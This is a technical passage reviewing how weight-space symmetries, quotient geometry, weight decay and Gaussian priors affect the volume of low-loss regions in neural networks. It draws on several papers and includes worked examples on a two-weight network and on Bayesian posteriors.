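Sareen and colleagues also ask how likely random starting weights are to fall within loss ε of a solution. They compare a network of n neurons with one of n + 1, and draw each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n in the first and between −1/√(n+1) and 1/√(n+1) in the second. For one input and one output, they derive

P(n+1)/P(n) ≥ 0.156·A·(n+1)²·((n+1)/n)^n·(ε/K)^(1/4).

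Here A is the sum of the absolute outgoing weights, and K bounds how fast the loss rises when the duplicates' incoming weights move apart so that their first-order effects cancel. The loss then rises only with the fourth power of the movement, which gives the exponent 1/4.

With A = K = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.95 at n = 4, 1.4 at n = 5 and 4.9 at n = 10. The guarantee that the extra neuron helps therefore starts at n = 5, or at n = 15 when ε = 10^−8.

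Sareen and colleagues conclude that the probability grows with width once a network is wide enough. But in their derivation they assume that the n-neuron network has n! isolated solutions with no flat directions, which is true only if the function needs all n neurons. The bound therefore applies only to the first spare neuron, and applying it repeatedly does not show that a second or third also helps.

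Much of the growth also comes from the narrower range of starting weights in the wider network. If the starting weights in both networks were drawn from the range −1 to 1, the same derivation would give 0.17 instead of 4.9 at n = 10. This is a lower bound, so the proof would no longer guarantee an increase, though the probability could still rise.

### From volume to generalization

Sareen and colleagues suggest that these effects may help explain generalization. Suppose a simple function generated the training data, with some noise added. Fitting the noise usually takes more neurons than the simple function does, so the simple function has more spare neurons and probably more volume. They do not prove this. However, the simple function does not fit the noise, so when the loss threshold is below the noise level, its weights are outside the low-loss region, however much volume surrounds them.

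*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that simpler functions get more volume when the data has no noise and the weights are drawn at random. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. The paper assumes that a narrow "teacher" network labels the data correctly. A wide network computes the same function as the teacher if some of its neurons match the teacher's and the rest have outgoing weights of zero, in which case the incoming weights of those remaining neurons can take any of the Q values.

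For 784 inputs, one output, 512 hidden neurons, a teacher with ten neurons and Q = 256, this fixes 10·784 + 512 = 8,352 of about 402,000 weights. The teacher's function therefore has a probability of at least 2^−66,816. Each additional spare neuron lowers this bound by a factor of 2^8, compared with 2^6,280 for a neuron that has to match one of the teacher's.

Buzaglo and colleagues prove that a random network that fits all its training data probably generalizes if the number of training examples is large compared with this bit count. In the example, guaranteeing an error below 5% with 99% probability takes about 930,000 training examples. The theorem links spare neurons to generalization for random draws, but the guarantee is weak for small datasets.

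### The advantage depends on the measure

The zero function had an advantage in the two-weight network because we measured area in a square. Suppose we instead fix the norm of the weights at 1 and measure length around the circle w1² + w2² = 1. At angle θ, the product w1·w2 is ½·sin 2θ, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5.

With s = 0.01, the product is within s of 0 on four short arcs with a total length of 0.08. It is within s of 0.5 on two longer arcs with a total length of 0.40, because the product changes slowly near its maximum. The function with product 0.5 now has five times the measure of the zero function, and this ratio grows as s shrinks. Functions with products between 0 and 0.5 also have more measure than the zero function.

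Weighting the square by a smooth density that is positive everywhere changes C but not λ or m, so it preserves the ordering at small ε. The circle reverses the ordering because it excludes the origin, where the axes cross, and most of the line on which each function lies. So a claim that simple functions have more volume needs a stated measure and a reason to think that measure is relevant to training.

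### Training does not sample by volume

Even under a suitable measure, a minimum's large volume doesn't mean that gradient descent will reach it. Sareen and colleagues call their analysis an existence result because it describes which minima exist, not which ones training reaches. They argue that sharp minima are harder to reach and that SGD noise pushes networks out of them, but they leave the connection to training dynamics for future work.

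Şimşek and colleagues trained networks with five hidden neurons to imitate one with four, starting from 50 random initializations. The solutions form a connected set, but training often failed to reach it. Networks with 45 neurons consistently reached a solution.

Their explanation involves saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. When a smaller network cannot fit the data, its solutions reappear in the larger network as families of zero-gradient points, which are often saddles. If the smallest network that can fit the data has 100 neurons and the trained one has 101, their approximation gives about 25 such families for every family of solutions that fit the data, counting only those that come from one solution of a 99-neuron network. In much wider networks, the families that fit the data outnumber the others. These counts do not measure volume. A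 saddle has zero volume, but training can still slow down near it.

Gradient flow also constrains duplicate neurons in a way that random sampling does not. Şimşek and colleagues prove that two identical neurons stay identical throughout training, while two different neurons can approach each other but never become identical in finite time.

Lau and colleagues found that the training method influences which solutions a network reaches. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings (momentum carries part of each step into the next). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower estimated λ and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss fell close to zero in most runs. The results fit the idea that more degenerate solutions generalize better. But every run used the same network design and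 data, so each function had the same volume in every run, and volume alone cannot explain why the runs ended differently.

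## Can the symmetries be divided out?

In the two-weight network, the square favoured the zero function and the circle favoured the other function, because the two shapes contain different stretches of every rescaling orbit. A natural remedy is to count each orbit as a single point. These points form the quotient space.

Reorderings can be divided out by dividing the total volume by M, the number of copies of each solution. All M copies have the same volume, so this counts each orbit once, and keeping any one copy gives the same result. Rescaling orbits are infinitely long, so there is no finite number to divide by. One option is to choose a slice, a rule that picks one weight vector from each orbit, and measure only at those vectors. Another is to define lengths and curvatures for the orbits themselves, without choosing representatives.

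### What remains of the two-weight network

Where w1 is positive, each rescaling orbit corresponds to one value of c = w1·w2. The slice w1 = 1 represents it by the point (1, c). For positive c, the slice w1 = w2 represents it by (√c, √c). On either slice, the low-loss region is a line segment instead of an endless band. The table gives its length for s = 0.1, both for the original task and for the version in which the network has to output 100:

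| slice | length when the product should be 1 | length when the product should be 100 |
|---|---|---|
| w1 = 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| w1 = w2 | 0.14 | 0.014 |

The two tasks tie on one slice and differ tenfold on the other, so the length of the segment is a poor measure.

The area that the segment sweeps out as it moves along the orbits works better. Write the weights as w1 = α and w2 = c/α. The area element is then

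dw1·dw2 = dc·dα/α.

Rescaling every point of the slice by all factors from 1 to e (about 2.718) makes ln α cover an interval of length 1 at every value of c, so the slice sweeps out an area of 2s. The choice of slice changes only where ln α starts, which does not affect the area. Each branch of the region therefore has an area of 2s, or 0.2, per unit of log scale, whether the target product is 1 or 100.

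Measured this way, the zero function also loses its advantage. The region where c is within s of 0 has a size of 2s per unit of log scale, the same as the region within s of 0.5. Its area in the square was larger only because its orbits there are longer. The orbit with product c covers ln(1/|c|) units of log scale in the square, which is 0.7 for c = 0.5 and 4.6 for c = 0.01. If the weights are drawn at random from the square, these longer orbits do make the zero function more likely, and dividing them out discards a real effect.

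### Why the answer usually depends on the slice

Take a ReLU neuron with p incoming numbers u and q outgoing weights v. Write u = α·û, where û has norm 1, and v = v̂/α, so that v̂ is what the outgoing weights become when the incoming norm is 1. In these coordinates the volume element is

du·dv = α^(p−q) · (dα/α) · dû·dv̂.

When p = q, the factor α^(p−q) is 1, and the swept volume is the same for every slice. Otherwise the volume depends on α, and therefore on where the slice crosses the orbit.

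On the slice where every neuron has incoming norm 1, α is 1. On the slice where the incoming and outgoing norms are equal, α = ‖v̂‖/α, so α = √‖v̂‖. Moving from one slice to the other multiplies the volume by

‖v̂‖^((p−q)/2).

In the digit classifier, a hidden neuron has p = 785 and q = 10. Suppose networks A and B differ in one such neuron, whose outgoing norm is 2 in A and 1 in B when its incoming norm is 1. If the norms vary little within each region, the choice of slice has the following effect:

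| slice | change in A's volume relative to B's |
|---|---|
| incoming norm 1 | none |
| equal incoming and outgoing norms | multiplied by about 10^117 |
| outgoing norm 1 | multiplied by about 10^233 |

If A's region is 10^50 times smaller than B's on the slice with incoming norm 1, it is about 10^67 times larger on the slice with equal norms. If all 256 hidden neurons differ in this way, switching slices changes the ratio of the two volumes by about 29,900 orders of magnitude.

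Changing the measure does not help, because more than one density cancels the effect of rescaling. Ordinary volume can be multiplied by either 1/‖u‖^(p−q) or ‖v‖^(p−q). The second density divided by the first is (‖u‖·‖v‖)^(p−q), which is constant along each orbit but differs between orbits. Choosing between the densities is therefore the same as choosing between the slice with incoming norm 1 and the slice with outgoing norm 1.

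The problem does not arise in attention with as many query heads as key heads, because the volume factor is 1. An invertible matrix g replaces α, and Haar measure on the group of invertible matrices replaces dα/α. The swept volume is then the same for every slice, as long as the query and key matrices have full rank. The volume factor is also 1 for a ReLU layer with no biases if each neuron has as many incoming as outgoing weights. Adding a bias to each neuron makes p − q equal to 1, and the resulting factors multiply across neurons. Doubling the incoming weights and biases and halving the outgoing weights of 512 such neurons changes the volume by a factor of 2^512, or about 10^154.

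### Two slices in practice

Pittorino and colleagues use the slice with incoming norm 1. To compare two trained networks, they normalize both and then align them:

1. Starting from the first hidden layer, divide each neuron's incoming weights and bias by the norm of its incoming weights, and multiply its outgoing weights by that norm.
2. Scale the last layer to a norm of √K, where K is the number of outputs.
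3. Again starting from the first hidden layer, reorder the neurons of one network to maximize the sum of the dot products between paired neurons' incoming weights.
4. Connect the networks by moving each neuron's weight vector along a great circle of its sphere, and the last layer along one of its own.

Scaling the last layer is not a weight symmetry, because it changes the output scores. But it doesn't change the classification error studied here, which depends only on which class has the highest score. The matching is simpler than weight matching in *Git Re-Basin*, because it uses only incoming weights and goes through the layers once. It recovers the right order if one network is a shuffled copy of the other, but it may miss the best order for two different networks. The matching also ignores biases.

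They applied this to a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, a small convolutional network and VGG16. They trained the two smaller networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (photographs of clothing in the format of MNIST) and CIFAR-10, and VGG16 on CIFAR-10 only. In each case they produced three kinds of solution. Ordinary SGD with momentum gave standard solutions, and replicated SGD, which trains several copies of a network and pulls them together, gave flatter ones. SGD from an adversarial starting point, prepared using randomly labelled images, gave sharp solutions that generalized badly. They examined the paths between five pairs of networks for each of the six possible pairings of these kinds, including each kind with itself.

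Alignment lowered the barriers between solutions. After alignment, the barriers were lowest between two of the flattest solutions and highest between two of the sharpest. Flatter solutions also lay closer together. Normalization barely changed the height of the barriers, but it changed the shape of the paths, so that the error rose more slowly near the flatter endpoint.

For VGG16, a barrier of about 20% training error remained even between the flattest solutions. Training the midpoint between the aligned networks to near-zero error and connecting it to both ends gave a path with one bend, along which the error stayed below 0.1%. The VGG16 solutions are therefore connected by a low-error path, but not by a straight one on this slice.

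Their flatness measure would have given the same values without normalization. They multiplied every weight by 1 + σz, where z is a random number and σ sets the strength of the noise, and recorded how much the training error rose. Rescaling a neuron before or after applying this noise gives the same network, so the measure is constant along each orbit. The link they found between flatness and generalization therefore does not depend on their slice, but the distances do. They did not measure volume. Apart from the biases, their normalized weights lie on a product of spheres with finite total size, so one could define a solution's share of that surface, but that share would depend on the slice. They acknowledge that other normalizations are also reasonable.

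In *The energy landscape of a simple neural network*, Gamst and Walker (2017) represented each set of equivalent weights by the member with the smallest total norm. For each neuron with incoming weights u and outgoing weights v, this means choosing the scale factor α that minimizes α²‖u‖² + ‖v‖²/α², which makes the rescaled incoming and outgoing norms equal. They then sorted the neurons in each layer by norm. Their ReLU networks had five hidden layers of five neurons, which gives 25 scale factors and about 25 billion orderings for only 136 parameters.

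They trained 320,000 of these networks to reproduce a function that another network of the same size computes exactly. Nearly all of them converged to a similar smooth approximation of it. Yet among a million random pairs of representatives, none were closer than about 4, and typical distances were 6 to 8. Rescaling and reordering therefore did not account for the variety of minima in this experiment. Sorting may exaggerate the distances, however, because a tiny change can reverse the order of two neurons with almost equal norms and move the representative a long way.

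### Defining geometry on the orbits

The most obvious way to define the distance between two orbits is as the shortest distance between their points. This works for reorderings, which preserve all lengths, but fails for rescaling. For example, the points (R, 1/R) and (R, 100/R) lie on the orbits with products 1 and 100, and are 99/R apart. This distance shrinks to zero as R grows, so by this definition all the orbits would be zero distance apart.

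A useful geometry needs a metric, which is a rule that gives a length to every small step, and rescaling must not change those lengths. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, assumes that such a metric is given and defines quotient flatness as the sum of the curvatures of the loss in all directions of the quotient space. (Despite its name, a larger value means a sharper minimum.) For a squared loss, L = (1/2n)·Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², at a point where the network fits all n training examples exactly, this equals

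F = (1/n)·Σ ‖aᵢ‖²,

where aᵢ is the gradient of the network's output on example i, taken in the quotient space.

Quotient flatness is constant along each orbit, but it depends on the metric chosen for the quotient. In the two-weight network, measuring ordinary length on the slice w1 = 1 gives F = 1 whether the product is 1 or 100. Measuring it on the slice w1 = w2 gives F = 2 for a product of 1 and F = 200 for a product of 100. Both metrics respect the symmetry, so the symmetry alone does not determine whether one of these minima is sharper.

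Miyagawa then derives an upper limit on F from the stability of SGD. Near a minimum, a step with learning rate η and a batch of B examples changes a small displacement ξ to

ξ − η·(average of aᵢ·⟨aᵢ, ξ⟩ over the batch),

where ⟨aᵢ, ξ⟩ is the dot product under the metric. The minimum counts as stable if the expected squared length of the displacement never grows, whatever ξ is. Adding this condition up over all directions gives 2F ≥ η·F²/B, and therefore

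F ≤ 2B/η.

When SGD takes its steps in the quotient space, large learning rates and small batches rule out sharp minima. Ordinary SGD takes its steps in weight space, where its stability depends on the position along the orbit. For example, with the loss ½(w1·w2 − 1)² and the metric from the slice w1 = 1, gradient descent in the quotient space is stable up to a learning rate of η = 2. Ordinary gradient descent is stable up to η = 1 at the minimum (1, 1), but only up to about η = 0.02 at (10, 0.1), a minimum on the same orbit.

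Miyagawa checked the limit on a ReLU network with ten hidden neurons and four inputs, trained on 25 examples that a four-neuron network had labelled. Eleven of the 27 combinations of learning rate and batch size were stable, and F was below 2B/η in all eleven. Since the limit is a theorem, this mainly confirms the calculation.

Linking F to generalization requires further assumptions. A small F limits how fast the output changes with the input at the training examples. If nearly all test inputs lie close to a training example, and the network is linear in those neighbourhoods, a small F also bounds the test error. In a second experiment, 28 of 32 networks fitted their training data, and all 28 had test errors well below the bound. Miyagawa drew the test inputs from small balls around the 25 training inputs, so the closeness assumption held by design. In the training run shown in the paper,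 F rose while the loss fell. Miyagawa notes that the evidence is limited to small networks and that the identity for F does not hold exactly for cross-entropy.

### A metric that comes from the outputs

In *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, Dong and Cheng (2026) use a metric in which the length of a small step is the root mean square change it causes in the network's outputs on the training examples. A step along an orbit has length zero, and rescaling the starting point does not change the length of any step. In the two-weight network, with its single example at x = 1, a step from product c to product c + dc has length |dc|, so the low-loss region has length 2s.

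This settles the choice of slice even when a neuron has unequal numbers of incoming and outgoing weights. It also means that neither volume nor curvature can rank minima with zero mean squared error, if the quotient space has the same dimension at each. Under this metric, a step of length r from such a minimum changes the outputs by a root mean square of r, so the loss rises to r² in every direction. For a small threshold s², the low-loss region around each minimum is therefore approximately a ball of radius s, and all the balls have the same volume. Miyagawa's F likewise becomes the dimension of the quotient space, which is the same for all of them. The minima can still differ at larger thresholds or under another loss.

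Dong and Cheng use the metric to separate two kinds of flatness. Moving along an orbit leaves the loss unchanged only because the weights are redundant, which they call false flatness. Low curvature in a direction across the orbits is a property of the function, which they call intrinsic flatness. The separation works only if the orbit directions are the only ones that leave the training outputs unchanged to first order. Every direction across the orbits must then change at least one output, and n outputs allow at most n such independent directions. A ReLU network with 784 inputs, 256 hidden neurons, one output and no biases has 200,960 weights and 256 scale factors, so it would need at least 200,704 training examples. Networks with far more weights than examples, which the volume hypothesis is meant to explain, cannot satisfy the condition at any setting of their weights.

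### Where the quotient space is not smooth

Both theories leave out singular points, where the quotient space is not smooth. For example, suppose two neurons have one weight each, a and b. Treating (a, b) and (b, a) as the same point folds the plane along the line a = b, where the two neurons are identical.

Rescaling causes a different problem. In the two-weight network, the points (1, t) and (t, 1) lie on the same orbit when t is positive, because they have the same product. As t shrinks to zero, (1, t) approaches (1, 0) and (t, 1) approaches (0, 1), which lie on different orbits. Every neighbourhood of the orbit of (1, 0) therefore overlaps every neighbourhood of the orbit of (0, 1), so no distance between orbits can separate them.

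Miyagawa assumes that the symmetries act freely and properly. Acting freely means that every transformation except the identity moves every point, which excludes networks with identical neurons, since swapping them changes no weights. Acting properly excludes orbits that cannot be separated from each other. These assumptions still allow two neurons with the same incoming weights but different outgoing weights. Only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the function, so a single function can still occupy a whole line in the quotient space. Miyagawa leaves the full quotient by permutations, with its singular points, to future work.

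Dong and Cheng also exclude these duplicates, along with neurons that contribute nothing. They divide the excluded points into finitely many smooth pieces, but this result assumes that the symmetries act properly on all of weight space. Rescaling does not, because a neuron whose weights are all zero is unchanged by every scale factor.

The excluded points have zero volume, but they matter when comparing volumes because they include the weight settings with spare neurons, where the surrounding low-loss region tends to be thickest. A theory restricted to regular points is therefore of little use for studying the simple functions that volume arguments rely on most.

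### Are the known symmetries all there are?

Taking the quotient by a group of symmetries removes only the redundancy those symmetries cause. All the transformations that preserve the loss form a group, but this group is often hard to describe, as Zhao and colleagues note in their survey, so researchers usually work with known parts of it.

Sussmann (1992) proved that if a tanh network with one hidden layer has the smallest number of neurons that can compute its function, any other network of that size with the same function differs only by reorderings and sign flips of the neurons. The proof uses the fact that tanh neurons are linearly independent unless one is constant or two are the same up to sign. Subtracting one network from the other gives a sum of tanh neurons that is zero everywhere, which is possible only if each neuron in one network cancels a matching neuron in the other. The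 theorem does not cover networks with more neurons than their function requires.

The results for ReLU networks are weaker. *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) shows that for every architecture whose layers never get wider, there is a network whose function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling. So no other symmetry can hold for all weights, but particular networks can still have additional ones.

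A small example shows how such a hidden symmetry arises. Let

f(x) = w3·ReLU(w2·ReLU(w1·x + b1) + b2) + b3,

with w2 and b2 positive. The inner ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the outer one always receives a positive input and passes it on unchanged. One can therefore raise b2 by any t > 0 and lower b3 by w3·t without affecting the function. No rescaling or reordering does this. If b2 is negative, the same change generally alters the function.

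Fixing w1 and w2 at size 1 removes the rescaling symmetry, but this hidden symmetry still makes the volume infinite on the resulting slice. Raising b2 and lowering b3 preserves volume in the remaining weights, and t can be arbitrarily large, so the earlier argument with equal-volume boxes applies again.

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, proved that if no layer is narrower than the input, some weight settings have no hidden symmetries. In their experiments with randomly initialized networks, hidden symmetries became more common as the networks got deeper and less common as they got wider.

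Networks with the activation function z² have more symmetries than the standard list suggests. Dong and Cheng use z² as their main worked example because a network with one hidden layer then depends on its weights only through the matrix Q = Σ aᵢ·wᵢ·wᵢᵀ, where wᵢ holds neuron i's incoming weights and aᵢ is its outgoing weight. With two neurons, outgoing weights of 1 and incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the output is x1² + x2². Rotating both incoming vectors by the same angle leaves this output unchanged, but the symmetry group Dong and Cheng use contains only reorderings and rescalings. Counting dimensions shows that every weight setting with two or more hidden neurons has extra directions like this, which change the weights but not the output. So none of these settings meets their condition for a regular point, and dividing by their group leaves some redundancy that using Q removes.

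In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) search for symmetries automatically. They train one network to change another's weights without changing its outputs, and they require successive changes to combine like elements of a group. In small linear and ReLU networks, the method found transformations close to the known symmetries. The researchers say the symmetries of most other architectures are still an open question.

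Most of their new symmetries preserve the network's outputs only on a given batch of inputs, so they are not weight symmetries in the strict sense. One family has an explicit formula. It applies to a network with one hidden layer of H neurons and a smooth activation function, on a batch of k inputs, with k smaller than H. If k of the neurons have linearly independent outputs on the batch, all the weights of the other H − k neurons can change freely, because the outgoing weights of those k neurons can be adjusted to restore the network's outputs on the batch. With 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons, ten outputs and a batch of 100, this leaves 327,128 free directions out of 406,528.

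Zhao and colleagues trained similar transformations inside Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, using a fixed text of 16 tokens. The transformations changed the selected weights by a median of 0.069%. The model's outputs on that text changed about 129 times less than under random weight changes of similar size. In a small sigmoid network, transforming the weights changed the outputs much more on new inputs than on the batch.

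The low-loss area of the two-weight tanh network stays infinite when each orbit counts once. If the batch is the whole training set, the explicit family shows the same for tanh networks with one hidden layer and more hidden neurons than training examples. The free weights can shift by any amount, and the compensating adjustments preserve volume. Dividing out this family as well would merge networks that give the same outputs on the training examples but different outputs on other inputs, and volume was measured to compare those networks.

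## Do weight decay and Gaussian priors make the volume finite and meaningful?

Some volumes remain infinite after dividing out the symmetries, because weights that the training data do not constrain can still grow without limit. Weight decay penalizes large weights and Gaussian priors make them improbable, so either one removes all the infinities at once, without requiring a list of the network's symmetries.

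### A penalty confines the region to a ball

Suppose training minimizes the penalized loss

L(θ) + λ‖θ‖²,

where L is never negative, as with squared error or cross-entropy. If the penalized loss is below ε, then λ‖θ‖² must be below ε too, so

‖θ‖ < √(ε/λ).

The penalized low-loss region therefore lies inside a ball around the origin, and its volume is finite.

In the two-weight network with ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, the ball has a radius of 3.2 and the positive branch has an area of 0.33. With λ = 0.0001, the radius is 10 and the area is 0.80. Each further tenfold cut in λ adds about 0.46 to the area, so the area still depends on λ, a training setting.

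A threshold on the penalized loss also no longer measures fit alone. A product of c requires a squared norm of at least 2|c|, so the lowest penalized loss is about 2λ when the target product is 1 and about 200λ when it is 100. With λ = 0.001, the lowest loss for the target of 100 is about 0.2, so the region below a threshold of 0.01 is empty even though the network can fit that target exactly.

The bound holds only if the penalty covers every parameter. If it leaves out the biases, a spare ReLU neuron can make the volume infinite again. Once its bias is negative enough to keep its output at zero on all the training data, the bias can keep decreasing without changing the training loss or the penalty.

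### The point that the penalty selects on an orbit

Let u be a ReLU neuron's incoming numbers and v its outgoing weights. Rescaling by α changes the neuron's share of the squared norm to

α²‖u‖² + ‖v‖²/α².

The loss L is constant along the orbit, so the penalized loss is smallest where this sum is smallest. The sum's derivative is zero when α⁴ = ‖v‖²/‖u‖². Both terms then equal ‖u‖·‖v‖, so the incoming and outgoing norms are equal and the penalty is 2λ‖u‖·‖v‖. Gamst and Walker chose this balanced point to represent each orbit. In the two-weight network, the squared norm is 2 at the balanced point (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1).

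In deeper networks, each weight between two hidden layers belongs to two neurons, so all the scale factors have to be chosen together. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, prove that there is still only one best choice, apart from degenerate cases such as a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. If the scale factors are written as exponentials, e^t, every squared weight contributes a term such as w²·e^(2(t1 − t2)). Such terms are convex, and so is their sum. (Scale-invariant weights have no balanced point, because shrinking them always lowers the penalty.)

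Training with weight decay may not reach the minimum-norm point on an orbit. Laurent and colleagues used weight decay to train many copies of OptuNet, a digit classifier with only 392 parameters. None reached that point on its orbit, so each had infinitely many equivalent networks with a lower penalized loss.

The length of training may explain this. Gradient flow on the loss alone keeps ‖u‖² − ‖v‖² constant for each neuron. A penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² makes this difference shrink in proportion to e^(−2λT), where T is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The paper's settings for OptuNet give λ = 0.0002 and T ≈ 1,126, so about 64% of the initial difference would remain. SGD noise can also change this difference.

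Reordering neurons doesn't change the norm, so all permuted copies of a balanced point have the same penalty. Flipping signs doesn't change the norm either, so (1, 1) and (−1, −1) also have the same penalty.

When a network has spare neurons, weight decay still leaves a continuous family of equivalent minima. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) considers splitting one ReLU neuron into copies whose incoming and outgoing weights are √ρ times the original's, with the shares ρ adding up to 1. Each copy contributes ρ times the original output and ρ times the original squared norm, so both totals stay the same and the penalty is equal for even and uneven splits.

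### The Gaussian mass of the two-weight region

A Gaussian prior expresses the same preference in terms of probability. If L is the negative log-likelihood of the training data, adding λ‖θ‖² to L is equivalent to assuming that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ² = 1/(2λ). The prior mass of a region is the probability that weights drawn from this distribution fall in it, so it cannot exceed 1 even if the region's ordinary volume is infinite.

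For the two-weight network, this mass has a formula. On the positive branch, write w1 = √c·e^t and w2 = √c·e^(−t), so that c is the product and t the position along the orbit. The area element is dc·dt, and w1² + w2² = 2c·cosh 2t. The Gaussian density is therefore

exp(−(c/σ²)·cosh 2t) / (2πσ²).

Integrating over t gives K0(c/σ²)/(2πσ²), where

K0(z) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−z·cosh u) du.

K0 is a Bessel function, one of a family of standard functions that have no simpler formula. It grows like ln(1/z) as z approaches zero and falls slightly faster than e^(−z) when z is large. The band around a product of 1 has width 2s in c, and there are two branches, so to first order in s its mass is

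2s·K0(1/σ²) / (πσ²).

With s = 0.1, the same calculation for target products of 1 and 3 gives:

| σ | mass near product 1 | mass near product 3 | ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0028 | 5.6 × 10^−7 | 5,100 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.0022 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.0097 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.0030 | 0.0023 | 1.3 |

A narrow prior rarely produces weights large enough for either product, and a wide one spreads its probability over weights that are mostly too large. The ratio falls towards 1 as σ grows, as it did when the weights had a maximum size R and R grew. The prior therefore makes the infinite volume finite, but the preference for 1 over 3 depends on the prior's scale.

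That scale has no obvious correct value. It could come from the distribution of the starting weights or from the prior that weight decay implies. If the training code averages the loss over n examples and adds (λ/2)‖θ‖², the implied prior has variance 1/(nλ). For OptuNet, which was trained on 60,000 images, σ is then about 0.29. A larger dataset would imply a narrower prior for the same network at the same λ.

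The simplest function keeps its advantage under a Gaussian. At σ = 1, the mass within 0.1 of a product of zero is 0.22, about eight times the mass within 0.1 of a product of 1. The Gaussian gives the same result as the square, rather than the circle, because it covers the neighbourhood of the origin, where the two axes cross.

If the two weights have different standard deviations, σ₁ and σ₂, then σ₁σ₂ replaces σ² in the formula. Widening the prior on w1 and narrowing the prior on w2 by the same factor therefore leaves every function's total mass unchanged.

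No finite prior can treat all points on a rescaling orbit alike. If a prior did, the infinitely many non-overlapping boxes in the proof of infinite volume would all have the same positive mass, so the total mass would be infinite. Kobialka and colleagues give the prior that matches the symmetry, with a density proportional to 1/(w1·w2) for positive weights. It is improper, meaning its total mass is infinite.

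### The densest point can hold little of the mass

The balanced point has the highest prior density on its orbit. It need not be where most of the mass lies, because rescaling a neuron with p incoming numbers and q outgoing weights also multiplies volume by α^(p−q). Multiplying the Gaussian density by this factor moves the peak to the point where

‖u‖² − ‖v‖² = (p − q)·σ².

The two points coincide in the two-weight network, where p = q = 1. They differ in the digit classifier, where a hidden neuron has p = 785 and q = 10. If σ² = 1/785 and the neuron's incoming and outgoing norms multiply to 1, the penalty is lowest when both norms are 1, but the mass per unit of log scale peaks when the incoming norm is about 1.27 and the outgoing norm is about 0.79. The mass per unit of log scale is about 10^41 times greater at this peak than at the balanced point.

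The weights with the lowest penalized loss are therefore a poor guide to where random draws from the prior would fall. The balanced point is also an unsuitable centre for a local measurement meant to capture most of an orbit's mass.

### What the symmetries do to a Bayesian posterior

In a Bayesian neural network, the posterior density of a weight vector is proportional to its prior density times the likelihood of the data. Laurent and colleagues write the posterior as a mixture over reorderings and rescalings of a standard network with sorted neurons of norm 1. If the starting weights within each layer come from the same distribution, all reorderings are equally probable in the mixture. Rescalings are not equally probable, because a Gaussian prior favours some scale factors over others.

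They illustrated this with 10,000 tiny classifiers, each with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output. In a plot of the two output weights, the main cluster appeared twice, as mirror images, because the two hidden neurons can be swapped. Normalizing the neurons and then sorting them left one copy.

Their larger experiment tested how well common approximations reproduce the posterior. For each of three tasks, they compared 100 samples from each method with a reference set of 1,000 independently trained networks. They used OptuNet for MNIST digits, and ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two sets of photographs with 100 and 200 classes. They measured the difference with maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples that is zero when their distributions match.

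The table shows the results for the Laplace approximation. The ten-network version combines ten Gaussians, one around each network. OptuNet's distances are on a different scale from ResNet-18's.

| task | networks | distance, original weights | distance, symmetries removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, OptuNet | 1 | 10.6 | 9.5 |
| MNIST, OptuNet | 10 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
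| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 10 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 10 | 0.5 | 3.1 |

Using ten networks helped in every case. Removing the symmetries brought the approximation closer to the reference for OptuNet but moved it further away for ResNet-18. This may be because shuffling gives all the weights in a layer the same distribution, which hides differences that sorting reveals.

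The reference is an approximation because it shows where SGD ends up, not the exact Bayesian posterior. An ensemble of ordinarily trained networks scored 0.0 throughout, as expected, because its members came from the same training procedure as the reference.

The symmetries also did not account for most of the variety. Among the 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, nearly all pairs disagreed to a similar degree on test images. Laurent and colleagues conclude that two training runs of this network are extremely unlikely to produce similar functions. Near-duplicates were more common for OptuNet.

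### Why one Gaussian can slide back to the prior

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight. It chooses the q that maximizes

(average of ln p(D|θ) under q) − KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term rewards fitting the data D. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(q/prior) under q, which is zero only if q and the prior are identical.

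Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, compare a q that covers one copy of a solution with a mixture that covers all M copies equally. Both predict equally well. If the copies don't overlap, the mixture has 1/M of the density of q wherever q lies, so

KL(q ‖ mixture) = ln M.

They call this difference the invariance gap. It is the extra penalty in the objective for describing one particular copy when any copy would do. For a layer of 512 neurons, it is ln 512!, or about 2,686. The gap disappears if q returns to the prior, which treats all orderings of the neurons alike, so the penalty pulls q toward the prior and away from fitting the data.

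Whether the data can outweigh the gap depends on how much there is. For Gaussian output noise, the best q satisfies

KL(q ‖ prior) ≤ Σ (prior variance of the output + y²) / (2 × noise variance),

summed over the training examples. The invariance gap cannot exceed this limit either. If the prior variance and y² are both 1 and the noise variance is 0.1, each example adds 10 to the limit. With 268 examples or fewer, the best q for a 512-neuron layer therefore cannot keep the copies apart.

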